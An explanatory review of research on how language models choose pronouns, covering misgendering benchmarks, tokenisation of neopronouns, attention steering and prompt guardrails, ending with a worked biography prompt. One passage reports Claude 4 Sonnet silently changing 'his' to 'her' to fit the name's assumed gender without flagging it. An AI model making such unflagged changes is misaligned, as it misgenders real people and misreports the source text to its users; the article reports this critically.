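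Most models that replaced a neopronoun with a wrong pronoun used *he* or *she*. They tended to write *she* for *xe* and *ze*, and *he* for *ae*, *co* and *thon*. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote *they* more often than any other model.

### Replacing a pronoun that seems not to fit the name

Shan and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the highest average, also made a different kind of error. It often "corrected" pronouns to match the gender it associated with the name. For example, one opening introduced Sophia, an author of children's fantasy, and mentioned "his book". The model repeated the sentence with "her book" and continued with *she*.

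In that opening, *his* could have been a typing error, and a careful editor might have asked about it, but the model changed it without flagging it. If Sophia uses *he*, the new text misgenders him, and a reader can't tell. Given the same sentence, DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced a discussion of whether *his* was a mistake. Shan and colleagues excluded R1 from their comparison because it kept commenting on the text instead of continuing it. Although this was a failure on a sentence-completion test, a question would have been better than a silent change in a biography of a real person.

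*Do They Understand Them?* asked models to infer a person's most likely gender from the pronoun in a sentence. When the sentence combined *he* with a typically female name, GPT-4o answered "male" in 98.2% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in only 41.7%. Pronouns don't determine a person's gender, so "male" is not strictly the correct answer, but the gap suggests that the name influenced Claude 4 Sonnet much more than GPT-4o.

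### Keeping two people apart

The tests so far involve one person at a time, but most news reports and many biographies mention several. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tests how mentioning a second person affects a model's choice of pronouns in German. A typical item says that a vet needed coffee because she had got up early, then that an owner was full because xe had just eaten a big meal. It ends with a gap: the vet said that ___ did not work at weekends. The model must fill the gap with *er* (he), *sie* (she) or one of the neopronouns *xier* and *en*.

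German should make this easier than English, because the article and the noun usually show gender too, as in *die Tierärztin*, which can only mean a female vet. With one person in the text, the models almost always used *er* and *sie* correctly, even when no earlier sentence had used the pronoun. They almost never produced a neopronoun unless one had already appeared, even after a gender-neutral noun such as *Tierarzt\*in*. They could repeat a neopronoun once it had appeared.

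Adding a sentence about a second person sharply lowered accuracy for all four pronouns. In most errors, the models copied the other person's pronoun. For GBERT-base, a small German model, copying accounted for 86% of errors when there was one such sentence. Human readers who filled in 600 of the items made no mistakes.

The most capable of the seven models Mewes and colleagues tested was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models. However, they cite a 2026 study by Gautam in which models that reason before answering scored barely above chance on the English version of the test. Kotek and colleagues noticed the same kind of confusion while preparing their collection of texts, but they limited each text to one main person because the volunteers who wrote the texts found it confusing to have more than one.

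### Rewriting a whole text

People often ask a model to summarise a message or change its tone, and the model then produces new references to everyone in it. Kotek and colleagues tested this with ProText, a collection of 640 English texts that includes the examples about the social worker and Mrs. Thompson. A hundred native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the texts, which average 66 words and read like everyday messages. Each text is about one main person. The writer refers to that person by a name, an occupation, a title such as *Mr.*, or a kinship term such as *husband*, and uses *he*, *she*, *they* or no pronoun.

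In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it more humorous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the pronouns in the rewritten texts, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

When the source used *he* or *she*, the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used *they* or no pronoun, both models frequently added *he* or *she* based on stereotypes, such as *she* for a nurse and *he* for a doctor. For nouns without a clear gender stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", the models wrote *he* more often than *she*.

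These errors were most common with titles and kinship terms and least common with occupations. This result depends partly on the scoring, which counts all of these pronouns as unwarranted additions. Many human editors would also write *she* for a Mrs. Thompson or *he* for somebody's husband, and they would usually be right. There is much less reason to write *she* for a nurse. A high error rate for titles therefore does not mean that the models misgendered that many people.

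In the rewrite of Mrs. Thompson's message, GPT-4o changed one of the three uses of *they* to *she*, replaced another with "Mrs. Thompson", and kept the third in a remark quoted from a colleague, Jenny. The *they* in Jenny's remark is the only remaining clue to Mrs. Thompson's pronoun, but a reader who has just seen her called *she* will probably think it refers to a team.

The figure of under 5% also leaves out an error in the opposite direction. In several rewrites, a model changed *he* to *they* or dropped it, which the researchers' rules allow. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this with a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. The researchers saw this only when *he* went against the job's gender stereotype or the job had none. A model could therefore remove *he* when rewriting text about a male florist who uses it, but keep it for a male plumber.

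The researchers found further problems, beyond the main person, in 2.2% of the data. Some concerned the writers of the messages, whose gender the text never mentioned. One writer had strayed into a national park while hunting, and GPT-4o's rewrite described a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. In another text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and the rewrite changed this to "her husband", apparently on the assumption that only a woman would have one. Some rewrites also changed nouns, such as "salesperson" to "salesman".

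Kotek explains in a blog post that reviewers of the paper asked for more models and prompts, and is confident that these would not change the results. That is plausible for the main finding, that models add gender where the source has none, but other work gives reason to doubt that their choice of gender would stay the same. Shan and colleagues had models continue sentences such as "My friend is a plumber" for 80 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote *she* for 72% of these friends, *he* for 26% and *they* for 2%. Several other models also favoured *she*, while Gemini 1.5 Pro used *he* and *she* about equally.

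Across these models, *they* rarely made up more than 10% of the answers about occupations, and no model produced a neopronoun that the prompt had not used. These sentences were not about real people, so an invented *she* harmed no one. But a model with the same habits, writing about Robin Hale from a CV without pronouns, would probably choose *he* or *she*, and the choice might depend on the model.

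The journalistic rewrites in ProText are the nearest evidence on headlines among these studies, but they give only a rough idea of what to expect because neither of its prompts asked for a headline. Headlines contain few pronouns because they have little room to mention anyone twice. The greater risk is a gendered noun, such as *salesman* for "salesperson" or *husband* for "spouse", and the rewrites contained errors of both kinds.

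### Turning one person into several

Gemini 2.0 Flash made other people plural besides the neighbour who became "the Jacksons". One message complained that someone was "not the best journalist" and that "their article" was hard to read. The rewrite mocked "these 'journalists'". In another message, the writer had called a roofer, and "they came pretty quickly". Gemini's version began "These guys materialized", which changed the number and, arguably, the gender.

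These errors are easy to miss because the rewritten text may still contain *they* and *their*. A program that only looks for an unexpected *he* or *she* would not detect the problem. Yet a biography that turned Robin Hale into a group of chemists would also get a basic fact wrong by describing one person as several.

More recently, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested models on reading pronouns rather than writing them. More than 40 model configurations and 73 people read 174 Reddit comments containing a form of *they* and classified the pronoun as referring to a group, to nobody in particular ("any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. Some comments were clear only in the context of the discussion. In one, the writer complained that "them" posted on social media but did not answer email, and an earlier comment showed that "them" meant a single artist.

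The best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was right in 94.5% of cases. A majority vote of the human participants was right in 86.2%, and only the best individual, at 95.7%, did better than Kimi K3. In Hartmann's first attempt, in 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 did not do the task well. By late 2024, a version of Claude Sonnet had scored over 80% on the material used to test GPT-3.

The best recent models can therefore usually tell a singular *they* from a plural one, at least in text where a careful reader could. Hartmann left out comments that were ambiguous even in context, and did not ask the models to write anything. The tests of writing by Hossain, Ovalle, Shan and Kotek and their colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer of the errors those researchers found, but these tests cannot show how many fewer.

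## Why do models slip, and can the model itself be changed?

A model may use the wrong pronoun because the right one is rare in the text it learned from, another person in the passage uses a different one, a name or occupation suggests a gender, or an instruction in the prompt has too little influence. Researchers have tried to remove some of these causes by working inside the model instead of changing the prompt or the finished text. This requires reading or altering the model's internal numbers, so they used models that anyone can download, most of them small.

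### Rare pronouns and split words

A tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, works from a fixed vocabulary. Many developers build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size, by which point frequent words have become single tokens and rare words are still in pieces.

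*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) connected this process to misgendering. Byte-pair encoding kept *him* whole but split *xem* into *x* and *em*, and *xirself* into *x*, *ir* and *self*. (The study used *xir* as the possessive of *xe*.) Forms of *he* and *she* took 1.20 tokens on average, compared with 1.87 for forms of nine neopronouns.

The pieces matter because a model stores one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. It uses the same embedding for *em* in every word that contains this piece, so the embedding gives little indication that *xem* is a pronoun. Ovalle and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, for signs of this, using a gap test based on the one by Hossain and colleagues. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose the stated pronoun in 96.8% of items with *he* but only 0.7% of items with *xe*. A model twenty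 times larger did no better on *xe*, at 0.3%. The researchers also let the models choose between a bare pronoun and one with a word such as "the" or "these" before it. The models wrongly preferred the extra word in 85% to 95% of items with *xe*, as if *xe* were a noun. They did so in only 4% to 24% of items with *he*.

The remedy they tested, pronoun tokenisation parity, gives a neopronoun the same treatment as *he* and *she*:

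1. List the forms of the neopronoun, here *xe*, *xem*, *xir* and *xirs*, with and without a capital letter. (*Xirself* is not on the list, presumably because *himself* also takes two tokens.)
2. Add each form to the tokeniser's vocabulary as a single token, with a mark showing that it begins a new word. Without the mark, the model would treat it as a piece of a longer word.
3. Give each new token its own embedding, which at first contains random numbers.
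4. Train the model further on text that uses the pronoun, so that the embeddings become useful. This extra training is called fine-tuning.

Little real text uses *xe*, so Ovalle and colleagues made their own. They took 462,345 Wikipedia biographies and replaced *he* and *she* with *xe* in 10% to 50% of the data, using a program that labels parts of speech to help choose the right possessive. They then either fine-tuned the whole model or changed only the embeddings. The second method relies on the grammar the model has already learned from *he* and *she*, and needs less computing time.

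The table shows how often the smallest Pythia model chose the stated pronoun, in per cent, when half of the training data used *xe*.

| Tokens for *xe* | What fine-tuning changed | *he* | *she* | *xe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing (no fine-tuning) | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Original | Whole model | 93.4 | 85.2 | 14.1 |
| Original | Embeddings only | 83.4 | 65.1 | 18.5 |
| New | Whole model | 96.0 | 88.9 | 26.7 |
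| New | Embeddings only | 77.5 | 58.2 | 58.4 |

The study's main result, the rise from 14.1% to 58.4%, comes from comparing two fine-tuned models that differ both in their tokens and in how much of the model was trained. The new tokens account for most of the rise, because training only the embeddings reached just 18.5% with the original tokens.

The method with the best result for *xe* lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points for *he* and 13 for *she*, compared with the original model. Ovalle and colleagues consider such a loss acceptable because it helps the group that the model serves worst, though they add that the right balance depends on the people affected. For a tool that writes about all kinds of people, fine-tuning the whole model with the new tokens may be the better choice. This hardly changed accuracy for *he* and improved it for *she*, but accuracy for *xe* reached only 26.7%.

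Even the model that scored 58.4% confused the forms of *xe* with each other, as in *xem* for *xir*, in 51% of items, down from 79% before fine-tuning. The researchers tested the method only on *xe*, and supporting *fae* or *ze* would require adding tokens and training again.

### Sentences about another person

The German test by Mewes and colleagues, in which a second person's pronoun misled the models, has an English predecessor called RUFF. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) built it from short stories about people in 60 occupations. One story begins with an accountant who had just eaten a big meal, "so her stomach was full". The next sentence is about a taxpayer who needed coffee because "their day had started very early". The last sentence mentions charges for preparing tax returns, with a blank for the possessive pronoun. The answer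 must be *her*, because the accountant would charge for this and the taxpayer would not.

For most models, the researchers scored the gap as Hossain and colleagues had, but with only four options (here *his*, *her*, *their* and *xyr*), so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tested 37 versions of nine model families, the largest being Meta's Llama 2 70B, and inserted zero to five sentences about the second person.

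Without an inserted sentence about somebody else, every model beat chance and the best reached about 95% accuracy. Accuracy was highest for *he*, then *she*, and lower for *they* and *xe*. Adding one such sentence cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, and Llama 2 70B was among the models with a large drop. Two people who completed 600 of the stories, with up to five inserted sentences, were each right 99.8% of the time.

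The size of the drop casts doubt on tests with only one person. When a text contains a single pronoun, a model can answer correctly by repeating it, without linking it to anyone. A high score on such a test may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles a news report with three people in it.

In RUFF, the smaller Pythia models scored below chance on *xe*, in line with the results of Ovalle and colleagues. But Llama 2 13B chose the right form of *xe* in 96% of stories without a second person, even though tokenisers often split *xe* into two tokens. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also did well on neopronoun gaps in 2025. Larger models can evidently learn to use a pronoun that is split into several tokens, so new tokens would probably help them less than they helped Pythia.

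*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when a second person appears in a story. It uses stories in which each possible cause of the model's choice leads to a different pronoun. In one, a technician is referred to as *they*, then a customer is referred to as *she*, and the model must fill in a missing pronoun for the technician. The model will choose *they* if it has linked the technician to the stated pronoun, *she* if it copies the most recent pronoun, and *he* if it follows the stereotype for technicians.

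The answer alone does not prove what produced it, so the researchers ran the model on a second story, copied selected internal values from that run into its run on the first story, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, if the copied values carry the link between the technician and a pronoun, then values from a story about a technician who uses *she* should change the answer to *she*.

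All three processes were at work in each of the six smaller models examined this way. In OLMo 2 7B, copying the values for the correct link changed the answer as predicted in 94% of trials, compared with 67% for the stereotype and 64% for the most recent pronoun. In Qwen2.5 7B, the stereotype had the highest rate, at 84%. Across a wider set of models with up to 72 billion parameters, a combination of the three processes accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. The study covered *he*, *she* and *they* but left out *xe* because it is rarely a single token.

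Trinley and colleagues found that copying the most recent pronoun is a separate process, while the processes that retrieve the correct pronoun and the stereotyped one overlap. Both retrieve a pronoun associated with an occupation, the first from the text and the second from training. Deleting the stereotype from a model might therefore also damage its ability to keep track of the technician who uses *they*.

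The study explains the errors but does not fix them. In Gautam's 2026 study, having models reason before answering did not solve the problem either.

### Names and occupations

The test by Hossain and colleagues showed that a person's first name can influence a model's choice of pronoun more than the stated pronoun does, even when the text mentions nobody else. This is probably because a name such as Maria appears with *she* almost everywhere in the training text, and one line in a prompt has to outweigh all those examples.

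Occupations have a similar effect. Gautam and colleagues gave their models only the last sentence of each story, so that any pronoun would have been correct. All the models tended to prefer *he*. The researchers note that this could partly reflect their choice of occupations or the wording of their sentences, and that a model's preference without context may not predict its choices with context. The preference also differs between models. Claude 4 Sonnet mostly chose *she* in Shan and colleagues' occupation test, so a correction that pushes one model away from *he* could make another model worse.

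The altered biographies that Ovalle and colleagues used for fine-tuning pair ordinary names with *xe*, which should in principle weaken the influence of names. But the researchers did not report accuracy by name, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### Switching off gendered neurons

A more direct approach is to find the parts of a model that produce gendered wording and switch them off. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, May 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A neuron is a small unit of the model that computes one number, its activation, for each token.

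The researchers ran feminine, masculine and neutral sentences through the models and recorded the activations. They assigned a neuron to a category if it was clearly more active for that category than for the other two, on several statistical measures. In Qwen2.5, between 78% and 91% of these neurons were in the first six layers. The researchers then asked the model to rewrite a sentence in one of the three forms and switched off the neurons for the other two. For a neutral rewrite, for example, they switched off the feminine and masculine neurons.

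They measured the effect by counting gendered and neutral words from a fixed list. The table shows how many percentage points the share of words from the requested category changed, compared with the same prompt without the intervention. InclusiveGender and GCGender are the two sentence collections they used.

| Requested form | Qwen2.5, InclusiveGender | Qwen2.5, GCGender | Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | Llama 3.1, GCGender |
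|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.89 | +0.10 |
| Masculine | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.33 | +0.76 |
| Neutral | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.31 | 0.00 |

These changes are very small, and the neutral form, which matters most for people who use *they*, improved in only one of four cases. Even in that case, the average rewrite contained 2.08 neutral words with and without the intervention, and their share rose only because the rewrites became slightly shorter.

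You et al. argue that their method is more selective than two earlier ones, which caused larger shifts in categories nobody had asked to change. However, one of their figures is doubtful. When Llama 3.1 rewrote InclusiveGender sentences in masculine form, the intervention raised the share of feminine words from 0.89% to 1.54%, but the summary of results lists this as a decrease.

Human ratings were more favourable. Two people judged 200 rewrites from each condition without knowing which were which. On average, the share they judged to express only the requested gender rose from 86% to 97% with the intervention. The share that kept the original meaning fell from about 96% to 93%, though one rater scored the intervention at 100% and the other at 86%. The paper does not give separate ratings for neutral rewrites.

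In the published examples, modifying the model improved some sentences and damaged others. For a sentence about a chairwoman and "her decision", the unmodified model avoided the pronoun, while the modified model wrote "The chairperson announced their decision". But when asked for a masculine version, the modified model called the chairwoman "the man" and left out her job. Its neutral rewrite of a sentence about a firefighter contained the ungrammatical phrase "rescued the child escape".

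A more basic limitation for biographies is that the method moves the whole text towards one category, so it cannot use *they* for Robin Hale and *she* for a colleague. Its word list also contains no neopronouns.

### Instructions that get too little attention

A model may also fail to follow an explicit instruction about pronouns. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 5,000 short professional biographies. Each prompt contained a biography followed by an instruction to replace "she" and "he" with "they" and then give the person's occupation.

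They suspected that the models gave too little attention to the instruction. Attention here means how a model weighs the previous tokens when it computes the next one. Each of a model's many attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among those tokens. If a short instruction follows a long biography, most of the weight may go to the biography.

Their method, PASTA, lets the user mark the instruction and then changes the weights in selected heads:

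- for a marked token, new weight = old weight / C
- for any other token, new weight = 0.01 × old weight / C

C is the number that makes the weights add up to 1 again. Suppose a head gives the instruction 10% of its weight and the biography 90%. PASTA reduces the 90% to 0.9%, so C is 0.109, and the instruction ends up with about 92% of the weight.

Applying this to every head at once damaged the output, at least on another task the researchers checked. They therefore tested each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept the heads that ranked high on all four. For the pronoun task, this left 86 heads in LLaMA-7B and 72 in GPT-J.

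The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models changed all the gendered pronouns, including *her*, *him* and *his*.

| Model | Instruction only | With three solved examples | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 36.2 | 32.1 | 91.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 66.3 | 55.3 | 95.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 60.9 | 80.7 | 96.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.7 | not tested | 98.1 |

Vicuna-7B is LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions. That training alone brought almost the same improvement as PASTA, and companies now train nearly all chatbots this way. Much of what PASTA corrected was therefore a weakness of models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

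A high score also did not guarantee a usable biography. One text described the exhibitions, residencies and degree of a photographer named Justine. With PASTA, LLaMA-7B wrote that Justine was a photographer and then kept repeating "They are a photographer". This removed every *she*, along with nearly all the information. Another biography mentioned a photographer named Eric and several other people. The output left out the others and said of Eric, "They are the photographer and authors" of a book.

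Zhang and colleagues tried to catch such failures with a fluency score, which is low for repetitive text, and excluded results below 3.0. The text about Justine scored 2.89. When they chose the heads without using the pronoun task, GPT-J still changed all pronouns in 88.6% of cases, but its average fluency was 3.00, right at the cutoff, compared with 5.91 with the instruction alone. Many of those apparent successes were probably repetitive too.

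The pronoun score itself had a worse flaw. It rewarded a model for leaving no *he* or *she* in the output, so an empty output got full marks. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, credit the paper's public peer review with noticing this, and replaced the score with another:

score = share of pronouns changed × share of the original's other words kept

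An empty text now scores zero, and one that changes every pronoun but keeps only half of the other words scores 50%. The new score still does not measure whether verbs agree with the new pronouns. As defined, it would give "they writes" a higher score than "they write", because "writes" is a word from the original.

Li and colleagues also developed an alternative to PASTA called SEKA. In an attention head, the weight of a token depends on how well its key, a list of numbers computed from that token, matches another list called the query. PASTA changes the weights after this comparison. SEKA changes the keys of the marked tokens before it. In simplified form:

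new key = k + gPk

Here k is the old key, and P picks out the part of it that lies in certain directions. This part grows by a factor of 1 + g, where g sets the strength of the change, and the rest of the key stays the same. To find the directions, the researchers paired short sentences with relevant and irrelevant questions and measured how the keys of the same words differed between the two cases. A variant, AdaSEKA, has four sets of directions and mixes them differently for each prompt.

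SEKA changes the keys, which is much faster than PASTA's approach because the software that normally speeds up attention never stores the full table of weights that PASTA has to edit. With Qwen3 8B, PASTA added 1.03 seconds per prompt and SEKA added 0.03.

The next table uses the new score, in per cent, and counts all gendered pronouns. The Qwen3 models are versions without instruction training.

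| Model | Instruction only | Instruction between asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.5 | 93.9 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.2 | 98.7 | 90.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.3 | 32.5 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.0 | 96.4 | 68.0 | 97.2 | 95.8 |

Only Gemma 3 4B gained much from either version of SEKA. The other models already scored above 90% with the plain instruction, and putting asterisks around it raised the scores of three of them slightly, with no downside. In the 2023 experiments, asterisks had lowered LLaMA-7B's score from 66.3% to 35.2%, so the effect of even this simple method depends on the model.

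PASTA did worse than the plain instruction on two of the five models, even though the table shows the best of three methods for choosing its heads. With the original method, Gemma 3 4B scored 16.0%, less than half its score without steering.

The results for Gemma 3 12B also complicate the explanation. Its best setting on the pronoun task had a negative g, which shrinks the selected part of the key instead of enlarging it. If weak attention to the instruction were the whole problem, the best g should have been positive, so an improvement from steering does not by itself confirm that explanation.

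All these scores are for an instruction to change every *she* and *he* in a text. A biography of Robin that also mentions Maria needs an instruction to change only the pronouns that refer to Robin. Increasing a model's attention to the broader instruction would make it misgender Maria more often.

### Who can use these methods

Pronoun tokenisation parity changes a model's weights (its parameters), so it requires a copy of the model and its tokeniser, and hardware for training. PASTA, SEKA and the neuron method leave the weights alone, but change attention scores, keys or activations while the model is writing. In practice, this also requires running the model on one's own computers or having the cooperation of whoever runs it.

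Organisations that run open models such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma can do all of this. Most people use models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini through an app or a paid connection, which gives them no access to these numbers. Their developers could add a tool for highlighting part of a prompt. Without one, a customer who wants the right pronouns in Robin's biography can change only the prompt and the model's output.

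## How well do prompt instructions work?

The shortest pronoun instructions state one person's pronouns in a sentence. Longer ones leave the model less to work out by adding the grammatical forms, examples, or rules for other people in the text. A general rule such as "do not assume anyone's gender" names nobody, so an application can attach it to every prompt. When Sitaram and colleagues tested general rules on meeting summaries, the share of summaries with a guess about gender fell by two thirds, but the share with a mistake fell by less than half.

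### From one sentence to a full set of rules

The simplest instruction just states the person's pronouns, such as "Sam Ortiz uses they/them". The model must then supply the other three forms and match the verbs. In 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet filled more than 98% of gaps with the right form of *they* when the prompt stated the pronoun.

The pronoun a model favours for a gap in a sentence can differ from the one it uses when writing freely. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 both ways. One prompt began "Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs. Reise was very stoic." The researchers checked which pronoun the model favoured for a gap in the next sentence, and also let it continue the text freely. Across three collections of prompts, the two methods disagreed about whether the model had misgendered the person in 20.2% of cases,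 and in 24.2% of cases with *xe*.

A full table of forms leaves the model less to infer, and it helps most with neopronouns, where it roughly doubled accuracy in the 2023 gap test. The declaration for Reise leaves out *xyr* and *xemself*, and in the free continuations the models sometimes wrote the wrong form of *xe* or switched to another neopronoun, such as *ze*.

Worked examples, which show the pronoun in use, helped older models with neopronouns in the gap test, but did not always help with *they*. *GATE X-E* (2024) counts the errors that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, made when rewriting English sentences with *they*. With examples in the prompt, possessive errors such as "they boss" fell from 16 to 1, but errors in verb agreement fell only from 13 to 11. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) quotes one of these agreement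 errors from a prompt without examples: "Does they come here every week?" The counts are small, but they suggest that examples of the pronoun do not reliably prevent errors in verb agreement.

An example can also be about the person the text describes. The models that Subramonian and colleagues tested used a person's pronoun more consistently when the opening of the text contained one more correct use of it. A prompt for a text about Sam could therefore include a sentence such as "Sam said they were pleased".

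If a text mentions several people, the prompt needs a rule for each. In English and German tests, adding a single sentence about a second person sharply lowered accuracy. Subramonian and colleagues also noticed that models tended to give everybody in a scene the same pronouns, but did not count how often this happened. For example, if a programmer used *xe*, the programmer's boss might too.

A prompt instruction can cover more than pronouns. The prompt for correcting misgendering in *MisgenderMender* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) gave the model a person's name, pronouns, gendered terms and deadname. It left out the person's gender identity, which the task did not require. A prompt for a new biography can also leave out the deadname, since there is no old text to correct and the model might use the name.

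An application can combine rules for specific people with a general rule for people whose pronouns nobody has supplied. Microsoft says that its writing assistant, Copilot, uses the pronouns on a colleague's profile if there are any, and otherwise uses the colleague's name or a neutral pronoun such as *they*.

### Naming the pronoun or asking for inclusive language

In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a declaration with a general request. They combined 40 sentences, such as "Hayden left ___ computer on", with 40 first names and put different instructions before the resulting sentences. They measured how each model divided its probability among the matching forms of *they*, *she* and *he*.

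The researchers report their results as regression coefficients. If the regression used the standard log-odds scale, the share for *they* is approximately:

share = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b))

Here a is the model's starting value and b is the effect of the added instruction. For Llama 3.1 8B, a is −3.25 and b for the declaration is 4.66, which raises the share from 4% to 80%. The table gives the approximate percentage shares for six models.

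| Model | No instruction | "You are choosing what pronoun to use" | "gender inclusive" language | "Hayden uses they/them pronouns" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-curie-001) | 8 | 9 | 14 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 3 | 19 | 56 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 5 | 32 | 75 | 90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 7 | 8 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 8 | 7 | 80 |

The declaration worked best in all six models. The request for inclusive language came close to matching it only in text-davinci-003, and had almost no effect on the Llama models. Only the two GPT-3.5 models in the table were trained to follow instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. Nearly all current chatbots have this training, so general rules should work better in them than in these Llama models.

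Reminding the model that it was choosing a pronoun raised the share for *they* in text-davinci-003 from 5% to 32%, even though the reminder didn't recommend any particular pronoun. Asking for the "best" word instead of the "most likely" one also favoured *they* in all six models. Watson and colleagues conclude that these models generally use neutral forms more when the prompt discusses language. However, the share for *they* fell slightly when the prompt asked for the word to "refer to Hayden", perhaps because this led the models to look for the gendered pronoun that best fitted the name.

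A chatbot's advice about pronouns is weak evidence of which pronouns it will use. It may recommend *they* when a user asks about inclusive language, then write *he* in a biography because the prompt didn't mention inclusive language.

When prompted for "correct", "natural" or "grammatical" language, the models used *they* about as rarely as when prompted to sound conservative, so a standing instruction to write correct, natural English might make them use *they* less. The researchers did not combine these requests with a declaration, which could well outweigh them.

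### A prompt for Sam Ortiz

Suppose an organisation needs a headline and a short biography of Sam Ortiz, an invented engineer who uses *they*. Sam's sister, Ana, uses *she*. The left column of the table, read from top to bottom, is a complete prompt.

| Line of the prompt | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Write a headline of up to ten words and a biography of up to 50 words about Sam Ortiz. Use only the facts below. | Invented details, such as a husband or wife |
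| Sam is one person and uses they/them: they, them, their, theirs, themself. | A *he* or *she* guessed from the name or job, a mixture of forms, or a biography of several people |
| Use plural verbs after "they" and singular verbs after "Sam", as in "They design bridges, and Sam teaches too." | "They designs bridges" |
| Sam's sister, Ana Ortiz, uses she/her. Do not use either person's pronouns for the other. | *She* for Sam, or *they* for Ana |
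| Where "they" could mean both Sam and Ana, use names. | Readers giving Ana credit for Sam's work |
| Call Sam an engineer and, if necessary, Ana's sibling. Do not use Mr, Ms or any gendered noun for Sam. | "Ana's brother", or "businesswoman" in the headline |
| For anyone else, use a name or job title unless the facts state their pronouns. | A guess about the councillor in the facts |
| Use pronouns for Sam as often as you would for anybody. | A biography that repeats "Sam" in every clause |
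| Do not comment on pronouns or gender. Return only the headline and the biography. | Remarks about Sam's pronouns or about the instructions |
| Facts: Sam Ortiz is a bridge engineer in Leeds. Sam and Ana founded Ortiz Bridges in 2019, and Ana manages its accounts. In 2025 Sam won a regional design prize for a footbridge in York. A local councillor presented the prize. | Gendered words in the source that the model might copy |

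A suitable headline would be "Leeds engineer Sam Ortiz wins prize for York footbridge". The biography could read: "Sam Ortiz is a bridge engineer in Leeds. They founded Ortiz Bridges in 2019 with their sister, Ana, who manages its accounts. In 2025 Sam won a regional design prize for a footbridge in York." The last sentence repeats Sam's name because "In 2025 they won" would use the right pronoun, but a reader might think the firm or both siblings had won.

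Nobody has tested this exact prompt, and a longer instruction does not always work better. In the 2023 gap test, listing all five forms slightly lowered accuracy for *they*. The lines that give Sam's and Ana's pronouns may be enough for a recent model. The other lines are worth adding if drafts contain the errors they address.

For someone who uses *xe*, the second line would list *xe*, *xem*, *xyr*, *xyrs* and *xemself*, and the example in the third line would use singular verbs ("Xe designs bridges"). The line about *they* meaning two people would be unnecessary.

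### Guardrails for 42 languages

An organisation that summarises thousands of meetings cannot write a prompt like Sam's for each one. Sitaram and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore studied general guardrails. They wrote one for each of 42 languages and dialects, because the usual English advice to write *they* does not apply to languages with different grammar. They then refined the guidance using comments from ten native speakers of each language.

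To test the guardrails, the team invented 20 meetings in each language and had the May 2024 version of GPT-4o summarise them with and without the guardrail. Human judges assessed the summaries in 27 languages, counting gender assumptions (gendering) and gender mistakes (misgendering) separately.

| Problem in the summary | Without guardrail | With guardrail | Languages in which it became rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
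| Gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |

The guardrails reduced assumptions in almost every language. They also cut the overall share of summaries containing a mistake from 26% to 14%, but they reduced mistakes in only about half of the languages.

The figure of 70% may exaggerate how often GPT-4o guesses in ordinary use. One of the study's prompts included the instruction to "specify the gender of all participants", which invites guesses when a transcript does not reveal anyone's gender. If this instruction led to more guesses without the guardrail, it also made the guardrail look more useful than it would be with a neutral prompt. Still, the result shows that a guardrail can have a large effect even when another part of the prompt encourages guessing.

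Some languages did worse with the guardrail. The researchers describe slight regressions in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, but in a figure caption they call the Russian one "very large" and also mention Dutch. With 20 meetings per language, one more faulty summary raises the rate by five percentage points, so chance could explain a slight regression but is a less convincing explanation for a very large one.

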